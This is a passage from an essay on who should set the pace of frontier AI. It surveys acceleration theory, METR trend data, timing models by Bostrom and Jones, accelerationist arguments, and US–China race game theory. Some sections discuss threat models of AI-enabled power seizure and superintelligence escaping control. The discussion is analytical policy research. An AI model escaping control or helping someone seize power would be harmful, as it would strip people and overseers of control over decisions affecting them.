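Political theorists have argued that fast change also affects who makes the decisions. In his 1997 essay *What Time Is It?*, Sheldon Wolin wrote that politics no longer moved at the pace of the economy and culture. Unlike a company launching a product, a democracy needs time for people with conflicting but legitimate claims to hear one another before they act.

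William Scheuerman developed the point in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). Under the classic separation of powers, legislatures debate slowly and make general rules meant to last, courts look back at what has already happened, and executives deal quickly with the present. When circumstances change fast, lasting rules go out of date, so legislatures pass vaguer laws and leave the details to the executive, which can gain power this way without seizing it. Companies also gain power because the people who run a technology can act at once. A pause like the two-week one OpenAI announced in August 2026 can begin and end within a parliament's summer recess.

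Hartmut Rosa added in *Social Acceleration* (2005) that democratic decisions tend to slow down as societies grow more diverse and complicated, because there are more interests to hear and fewer shared assumptions to start from. Democratic decisions therefore take longer even as the changes they must address speed up. Politicians spend more of their time reacting to deadlines that others set, and many decisions pass to markets, courts and private individuals.

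These theorists were writing about modern society in general. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, connects their work to AI. He notes that people worried about superintelligence perceive the same acceleration and often expect it to end in a singularity. But he also says companies decide so much because governments have deliberately transferred decisions to markets. If he is right, slowing AI would not by itself return the decision to the public, because a government that had chosen not to supervise the industry could still leave it unsupervised.

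### How much changes while people decide

If a capability doubles every T months and a decision takes D months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) before the decision takes effect.

| Decision | Growth if T is 4 months | Growth if T is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency law, 2 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Citizens' assembly, 9 months | 5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Ordinary law, 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |

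The best-known estimates of T come from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete a set of tasks, then fits a curve to each model's results showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take professionals two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster.

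METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days for its whole series and 130.8 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks were overdue, because METR had warned since May that its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

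The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Errors of that kind could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. That is reassuring about the trend, but the formula magnifies small errors. If a doubling time of four months is wrong by 10 per cent, growth during a 24-month law could be anything from 44-fold to 102-fold.

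A 64-fold longer horizon also does not mean that AI has become 64 times as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say how many times better one model is than another. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while ordinary jobs are messier. Naam finds that on real work at Google and OpenAI, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine and 16 minutes respectively. Extrapolations from METR's tasks imply lengths more than 30 times as great.

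A constant gap of that size would not change the formula, which depends only on the rate of growth. But Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. OpenAI reports faster gains at lower success rates. In March its agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long, so the length they could manage about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Which success rate matters depends on the rule, because an employer needs reliable work, while an attacker who can try many times may need only one success.

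The European Union's AI Act shows how long ordinary legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were able to add them only because they were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later, 52 months after the proposal. At METR's long-run rate, time horizons grew about 250-fold in those 52 months.

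However, growth in capability makes some laws more obsolete than others. A ban on fraud applies whatever tools the fraudster uses, while a rule about a particular technique can fail as soon as engineers find another. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the Commission can change that figure without a new law. Careful drafting can therefore make up for some of the delay, though it gives the executive more power, as Scheuerman would expect.

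### A century in a decade

The trend in coding tasks may understate the coming pace of change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that AI's total capacity for mental work is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. Once AI's capacity is similar to humanity's, research as a whole would speed up enormously. Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth apply here too.

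MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining that everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 arrived in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb early in 1927. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In reality the crisis lasted 13 days, and Robert Kennedy later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

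If everything accelerated equally, the same history would happen faster, but people do not think or learn any faster, and institutions keep their timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a rigid timetable, they cite American regulators' key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in 2020, which took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because regulators had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

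Some people expect to hand these problems to an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues the goals people intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for some tasks, such as searching for new drugs, but they think several decisions cannot wait, partly because some dangers would come before superintelligence. A politician or the head of an AI company might use a less advanced system to seize power, and would then control any superintelligence that might have helped to remove him. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and leaders who take office just before an intelligence explosion may still be in office when it ends. Early rules can also last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years.

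Their most interesting example is a bargain that is possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise now to share power and respect the other's sovereignty if it builds superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, but a country that has already won has no reason to make the promise.

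### What it is worth to wait

Lock-in happens when a choice becomes impossible or very hard to reverse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why someone who expects to learn more should be slow to make such a choice. They were writing about developing natural areas that nobody could restore, but a simple two-period example shows how their argument applies to AI.

Suppose a country can build a powerful system now or wait for one period, and nobody can ever switch the system off. Building now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, there is a 60 per cent chance that the system brings a benefit of 100 and a 40 per cent chance that it does 100 worth of harm. Building now is therefore worth 10 + 60 − 40 = 30 on average, which is better than never building. But if the country waits and learns in the meantime how the system would turn out, it can build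 only in the good case. Waiting gives up the first 10 but is worth 60 on average, twice as much as building now.

The result depends on three assumptions. If people could switch off a bad system at the end of the first period, building now would be worth 70 and waiting would be a mistake. The same is true if nobody learned anything by waiting, because building later would then be worth only 20. And if the first-period benefit were more than 40, the country should build at once, even though it could not undo a bad result. Waiting can also be irreversible, for someone who dies of a disease that the system would have cured. Researchers who build economic models of the best pace try to weigh such losses against the danger.

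This calculation matters for democracy because elections can correct mistakes only while voters still have a choice. If a government locks in a system that most people later regret, they can vote the government out but will still have to live with the system. The calculation is not in itself an argument for democracy, since a dictator could do it too.

### Could institutions speed up instead?

Parliaments can act quickly when they have to. In March 2020 Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to royal assent in six days. The Act also supports Scheuerman's worry, since it gave ministers sweeping powers, although Parliament kept a vote on renewing them every six months. Halting an activity may be easier to agree on than regulating it well, so a legislature could stop a training run long before it agreed on permanent rules.

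Legislators could see the pandemic, but an acceleration inside a company may show up only in data that the company has redacted. If the harm is irreversible, a response that begins afterward comes too late. Governments could agree on emergency rules in advance, but they would still need to know when the emergency had begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a definite sign beforehand, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because with a series of modest advances there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something serious is happening.

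AI might also help people deliberate faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for systems that check arguments, forecast the effects of policies and help rival governments find agreements. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for a couple of months. They also warn that people may become more stubborn once they know how persuasive machines can be, and that officials in sensitive posts often cannot use the best models. AI companies can use those models, as well as ones that nobody outside the companies has seen.

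Political decisions also call for judgement, which AI is weaker at. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This could change quickly, but for now AI seems to speed up its developers' work more than the work of anyone who would have to regulate them.

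A more radical reply is to reform slow institutions and leave the technology alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse lean this way. They do not claim that very rapid progress would be worse overall, and most of their advice is about preparing for it. The formula gives this reply some support, because the growth during a decision depends only on the ratio of D to T. With a four-month doubling time, cutting a decision from 24 months to 12 reduces that growth from 64-fold to 8-fold, as halving the pace of the technology would. But if the doubling time then fell to two months, the growth would be 64-fold again.

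Reform can remove delays that serve no purpose, which would be worth doing regardless of AI progress. Other delays are part of what makes a decision democratic. Notice before a public meeting gives people time to attend, and a second vote gives opponents time to persuade the majority that it is wrong. A legislature that removed these delays would decide faster, but with less public participation. Reform also takes time, often years if it needs a constitutional change, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Faster institutions can therefore reduce the need to slow AI down, but probably can't eliminate it.

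Whom the remaining delay harms depends on which demand the public makes. A slow parliament can lose its chance to object under public control, whereas under authorisation it keeps its choice however long it takes. The delay then harms the developers and everyone who would have benefited from the technology sooner.

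## The case for building transformative AI faster

About 62 million people die every year, or 170,000 a day. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, then delaying it while a parliament deliberates means that people die who could have been saved. This is the most serious argument for accelerationism, and many people who reject accelerationism accept part of the argument. Accelerationists add that AI would end poverty and protect people against dangers other than AI, and that inventors don't need anyone's permission. The claim about permission concerns rights and the others concern results, so a person can accept one kind without the other.

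### Cures, growth and protection

The investor Marc Andreessen made the medical argument in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto of October 2023. He wrote that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He concluded that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

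The next day another writer in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. The question about medicine is fair, because hospitals could keep adopting existing AI during a pause at the frontier. But if the largest medical gains need AI that can do research by itself, a pause would delay them. Amodei, who announced Anthropic's slowdown in 2026, had argued two years earlier that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, so by his own account slowing down risks delaying that progress.

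In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) hopes for medical advances beyond faster drug discovery, such as regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost and returning old people to youthful health. He told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock" and that any path to a really great future must sooner or later pass through it.

The argument from growth starts with the United States, where output per person has risen by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers what would happen if AI raised that to 10 per cent, a rate he calls extraordinarily rapid but some observers think is possible. At that rate, a family living on three dollars a day would double its income in about seven years instead of 35, provided that its income grew as fast as the average. It might not, because if machines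 did most of the work, most of the income could go to their owners. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists the division of income between labour and capital as an issue alongside growth.

Accelerationists also point out that the world without superintelligence is not safe. Bostrom expects the danger from other new technologies to increase, and thinks that a superintelligence with the right goals could help governments avoid wars and counter engineered diseases. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument with a 2020 growth model. In his "time of perils", a society is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Faster growth may improve its long-run chances by shortening this period, even if the risk rises at first.

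But AI may add to these dangers before it removes any. Bostrom himself thinks that systems just short of superintelligence could set off a major war or spread the ability to make biological weapons. He takes this as a reason not to linger at that stage, but it could also be a reason to delay reaching it until governments have better defences.

### Innovation without permission

The argument about rights is usually called "permissionless innovation," after a 2014 book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. He holds that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm. He argues that regulators can deal with most problems once they appear. In his view, nobody can list in advance what people will do with a general technology, and a licensing office would block many good products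 without the public ever knowing what it had missed. In 2025 Thierer supported a proposal in Congress to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years.

Santi (2025), in *The Future Won't Wait*, makes a similar argument against the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has proposed taxes to discourage excessive automation and a duty to consult employees before firms introduce new tools. Santi mocks the idea that technologies should wait for professors to let them exist, and wants societies to change their institutions instead. But technologies exist only because people build them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed theirs in 2026.

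Thierer's default works well for harms that people can correct later, but it gives much less guidance about a harm that nobody would survive. His exception for serious harm could cover superintelligence, but someone still has to judge whether the case for harm is compelling. He would place the burden of proof on those who fear the technology, while the consent argument places it on those who impose the danger.

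Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes much further than Thierer. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped found the movement online in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Gizmodo connects Andreessen's manifesto to e/acc, which wants to remove safeguards from technological development. Its founders said that the universe tends towards greater intelligence and that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. On that view, machines replacing people might not be a catastrophe. This fits poorly with the medical argument, which appeals to people because they want to stay alive.

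A more moderate worry is that fear will produce bad laws. New Humanist reports that the investor Peter Thiel was among the first to warn that overregulating AI out of fear could do more harm than good. The magazine notes that he has invested in several AI companies, but takes the warning seriously because frightened democracies have often turned to emergency powers.

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI) for decades, attacked the proposed slowdown two days after Amodei's essay of September 2026. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) grants that the industry is proceeding without adequate care and that the risks are real, but he finds sincere worry mixed with self-interest and elitism. He argues that people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives and that grandiosity can overtake any person,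 company or nation, so it is a mistake to think that the main task is to get AGI into the right hands.

If Goertzel is right, Anthropic should not decide how fast everyone else may go. But developers who want to speed up also tell themselves flattering stories, and Goertzel says he shares this psychology to some extent. His argument is a better reason to put outsiders in charge of the pace than to raise it.

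### What a year of delay costs

The medical argument can be put as a formula. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent a share f of those deaths, and that a delay of t years would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δp. For people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

Δp > f × 0.75% × t

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay must lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.375 percentage points to save lives overall, and a five-year delay by more than 1.875 points. The one-year figure corresponds to about 31 million deaths.

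Whether a delay meets this threshold depends on how large the danger is and how quickly people can reduce it. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, nearly three times the reduction needed to justify the delay. If the chance is 1 per cent, the same work lowers it by only a tenth of a point, and waiting loses more lives than it saves. So people who agree about the value of life can still disagree about delay because they disagree about the danger.

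The formula counts deaths rather than years of life. An ordinary medical advance might give an old patient ten more years, while a catastrophe would take about 40 from the average person. If the formula counted years, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.09 percentage points to be justified, a quarter of the reduction required when counting deaths. If AI stopped ageing altogether, people who died just before it arrived would lose centuries, as would people it killed, so counting deaths would be roughly right.

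It also leaves out people not yet born, income growth, other dangers that AI might remove, and disasters that would leave people alive but powerless. It assumes that slowing frontier AI would delay all of the medical benefits, although some would come from existing AI, and that delay makes AI safer. Clinical trials would slow the arrival of cures, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a year's delay in AI would still push all of those cures back by a year.

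### Bostrom's two answers

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives with every second it delayed settling them. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems bound to advance technology as fast as possible.

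Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that speed hardly matters compared with safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. Because one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

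This holds only if possible future lives count as much as existing ones. In the same paper, Bostrom considers a person-affecting view, on which only people who exist or will exist anyway have moral claims. On that view, extinction is bad because it harms those people, and speed matters again because they may die of old age while waiting for the technology.

He developed that view in his 2026 paper, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between never building superintelligence and building it now, with an immediate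 chance x of killing everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure should not be taken as a recommendation, because it leaves out the option of building transformative AI later. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and a little over nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the danger is soon gone, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

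These short delays depend on a questionable simplification. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Using the actual rate in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at 1 per cent a year the best delay would be nearly nine years. A slowdown of the length Amodei discusses would be longer than the best delay on Bostrom's figures but shorter than the best delay on these.

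Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future makes waiting more attractive, because centuries of extra life then count for less. Assuming that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fortieth has the same effect. Assuming a much better quality of life after superintelligence makes waiting less attractive.

His most useful model separates the time before anyone can build the system from the time between building it and deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly, even sooner than would happen by default, and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can run safety tests during the pause, launching only when the tests go well is better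 than launching on a fixed date. That works only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when the results are bad.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or exempt the armed forces and move the work into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might improve during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary halt could become a permanent ban. These are possibilities rather than measured effects, but the simple formula leaves them all out.

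A deeper objection is to using average lifespan as the test. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, launching a machine that killed 96 per cent of people at once and let the others live for 1,400 years would pass the go/no-go model's test, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous, so people evidently care about more than their expected years of life. Bostrom does not claim otherwise. In the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that finding the best date all things considered would require weighing other important factors.

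### How much danger growth can justify

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for wealth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year people use it. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ, which also measures risk aversion.

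When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for consumption 55 times as high. When γ is 2, society should stop the AI after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not start the AI at either value of γ.

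The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. Based on how much Americans pay to avoid risks, Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. On that estimate, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum well-being that consumption could bring. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 7 per cent.

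Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that Jones finds acceptable if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent, first with death rates unchanged and then with them halved.

| γ | Growth only | Growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Growth is therefore a weak reason to take a large risk, unless people value extra wealth much more than Jones thinks plausible. The accelerationist case depends on medical advances that do much more than cure a few diseases, since halving the death rate in Jones's model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

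When Jones gives the future more weight and AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, by contrast, concern for future generations settled the matter in favour of safety. The results differ largely because Jones compares using the AI with never using it, so refusing means that nobody ever gets the longer life. If people can wait and use a safer version later, future generations lose almost nothing by the delay.

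Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall may be best. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *The AI Dilemma*, and reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had hidden some of the best solutions. With the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it had seemed not to be. Spending money on safety is another alternative to never using the AI. Jones values an American life at around 10 million dollars, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about 100,000 dollars to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption. He later examined how much to spend in a separate paper.

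His models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He observes that many people see extinction as worse, and including that view in the models would lower the limits in the table.

### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt AI once it exists. Its model is about adoption more than frontier development, but unlike the other models, it includes people learning over time whether the technology is dangerous.

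They assume a 20 per cent chance that the technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot give it up. Damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that one is still coming, from 20 per cent at the start to about 8 per cent after 20 years. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where misuse would do the least harm, and in the rest as confidence grows.

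If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old at 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when misused, and because more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short wait gives up less of it. This result applies only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster.

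Private firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this, and so could a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record.

Two assumptions make the model more favourable to delay than it might otherwise be. First, it assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology, whereas many real harms appear only with wide use. Acemoglu and Lensman say that relaxing this assumption could justify early experiments in some sectors. Second, they measure benefits as output and give no separate value to a longer life, the consideration that changed Jones's answer most, so an accelerationist can fairly say that the model leaves out the medical argument.

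### The best pace for whom?

All of these models describe the best pace for a whole population, but people within it have different interests. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting another year benefits a person roughly when it lowers the danger from AI by more than that person's chance of dying that year. If the danger is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth in the first year, waiting removes two percentage points. An 85-year-old in a rich country has about a 10 per cent chance of dying within a year, so would lose by waiting. A 25-year-old has about a 0.1 per cent chance and should prefer to wait around 20 years, until age has raised their risk of dying and safety work has removed most of the danger from AI. A 25-year-old with an incurable disease would lose by waiting, as the 85-year-old would.

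How long people would choose to run the AI also depends on their wealth. With γ at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, Jones's average American would run it for four and a half years. An American with twice the average consumption would not run it at all, since he has more to lose and gains less from extra money. At a risk of 2 per cent, the average American would refuse too, but someone with half the average consumption would still accept. People in the poorest countries have even more to gain. As the table shows, people with the same income can also differ widely only because they feel differently about risk.

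Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date for transformative AI, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long. He rejects the view that about 70 years is a full life, a view that would favour the young and a later date. Concern for family does not obviously favour either date, since the old care about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents.

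Experts could not determine the right pace from the facts alone. Even if everyone agreed on the danger, the speed of safety research and what AI could cure, some people would be better off if transformative AI arrived early and others if it arrived late. Settling conflicts of this kind is one of the main purposes of a political procedure. A company that picks a date also settles the conflict, but without hearing from most of the people involved.

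### From the best pace to the right to choose it

Under these models, it is hard to defend a large gamble for the sake of wealth alone, and equally hard to treat a long delay as harmless. The results depend on the chance of catastrophe and the rate at which research reduces it, but the models cannot be used to estimate either. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

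Bostrom's numbers also have no bearing on legitimacy. Even if they were exactly right, and launching next year would give everyone the longest expected life, developers would not thereby have the right to launch. His own comparison is to surgery, and a surgeon who is right about the odds may not operate on a patient who has refused. A defender of speed therefore needs a further premise to show that developers may set the pace. One candidate is that good results confer the right to act. But doctors, employers and governments could all use that premise to override people for their own good, and few accelerationists would accept it from a regulator. The other is Thierer's position that building AI needs no permission, which runs into the problem of harms that nobody can correct.

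An accelerationist can answer that the surgery comparison is unfair to people who want the operation. A surgery patient chooses only for himself, whereas a moratorium would make everyone wait, including cancer patients who would gladly take the risk. He may ask why denying people a cure doesn't require their consent if exposing them to danger does. This is a strong reply. Most people do think that killing someone is worse than failing to save him, which gives those who refuse the risk some advantage, but they also think a government needs a good reason to keep a treatment from dying people. The reply shows that both launching transformative AI and waiting impose something on people who object, which is a reason to let the public, including the sick, weigh the two rather than a reason to let companies decide.

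Accelerationists may still distrust the public's choice, because healthy people could keep voting to wait. Bostrom describes how this might happen even if everyone is rational. If the people with influence over the date are always neither very old nor very sick, they will always do better by waiting a few decades. By then, a new group in the same position will have replaced them, and it will also want to wait. A delay that each group thought was temporary could last forever, and the people who needed the technology most would die without it.

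But old people do vote, and in most democracies they vote more than the young. Decisions to delay AI could also expire after a fixed time, so that supporters would have to argue for them again with new evidence. The problem is harder to solve for poor people abroad. In Jones's model they have some of the strongest reasons to want AI soon, but they could not vote in a US referendum. They also have no say in board meetings in San Francisco, where the people choosing the pace are mostly healthy and rich. Under these models, such executives should be among the most cautious people. Many have pushed ahead anyway, which suggests that profit, glory or fear of a rival matters more to them than the considerations in these models.

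## Whether one country can slow down alone

Fear of a rival is also the main political argument against letting voters set the pace. If the US government slowed AI down because Americans voted for it, and China carried on at full speed, China might build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the United States. Obeying the voters could therefore end American self-government. It might not make Americans safer either, since a Chinese superintelligence that escaped control would endanger them as much as an American one.

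This argument has support in both American parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the argument against the Statement on Superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the institute as warning that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointing out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. When reporters asked President Trump about a slowdown in September 2026, he replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Multiple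 Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made a case for racing that people worried about safety can accept. He wanted the United States to race so that it could slow down later, using part of "a healthy lead" for safety work when the danger was greatest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that his plan works only if China refrains from attacking while it falls behind, and if the United States is then both able and willing to impose safety rules on China. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, so winning the race would not guarantee self-government. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for voters to debate the danger during the race.

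### Two games with different answers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to test the objection. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to pace or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for the country choosing, in two games.

| Its choice | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
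| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In both games, the countries do better if they both pace than if they both race. The games differ only in what a country gets by racing alone.

Let p be the probability that the other country will pace. Pacing is then worth 4p on average. In a stag hunt, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so pacing is better if

4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3

A government that is 80 per cent sure that its rival will pace has an expected payoff of 3.2 from pacing and 2.8 from racing. If it is only 50 per cent sure, the expected payoffs are 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it should race even though it would prefer that nobody did.

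In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Pacing would be better only if p were more than 2, which is impossible because a probability can't be more than 1. A government in this position should race however much it trusts its rival, unless something changes the payoffs.

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, believe that the AI race is a stag hunt, a name taken from a parable of Rousseau's (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted by a passing hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter chases the hare only when he stops trusting the others. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

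Landemore and Tang describe two stag hunts, one inside the other. Companies fear one another, and so do the governments in Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials cite China as their main reason for resisting binding rules at home, so Landemore and Tang write that "the outer race is the inner one's best excuse". Since nobody in a stag hunt wants to race alone, they think the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way to check that the others are really pacing themselves, and a witness that every party trusts. The embedded evaluators of 2026 could do some of the checking. But the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so their word would not reassure a rival company, much less a rival government. Landemore and Tang would have a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity serve as the witness.

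Their conclusion depends on the hare being worth less than the stag. Katzke and Futerman defend a similar claim in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), where they call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They think racing is so dangerous that even a selfish state would prefer joint restraint. A government that expected superintelligence to be safe, and expected the first country to build it to dominate the others, would disagree, because it would value racing alone at 5 rather than 3.

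### How the danger decides the game

Roussel and colleagues built a model in which this preference depends on several conditions, including how bad losing control of superintelligence would be. They give a safe victory a value of 1 and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

A simplified version shows why the size of the danger matters. Suppose two equally matched states compete for a winner-take-all prize worth 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to arrive first, but with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe its average payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. Racing alone is therefore worse than a joint pause if C is more than about 2.3. If the government thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1 per cent, racing alone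 is worse only if C is more than 49.

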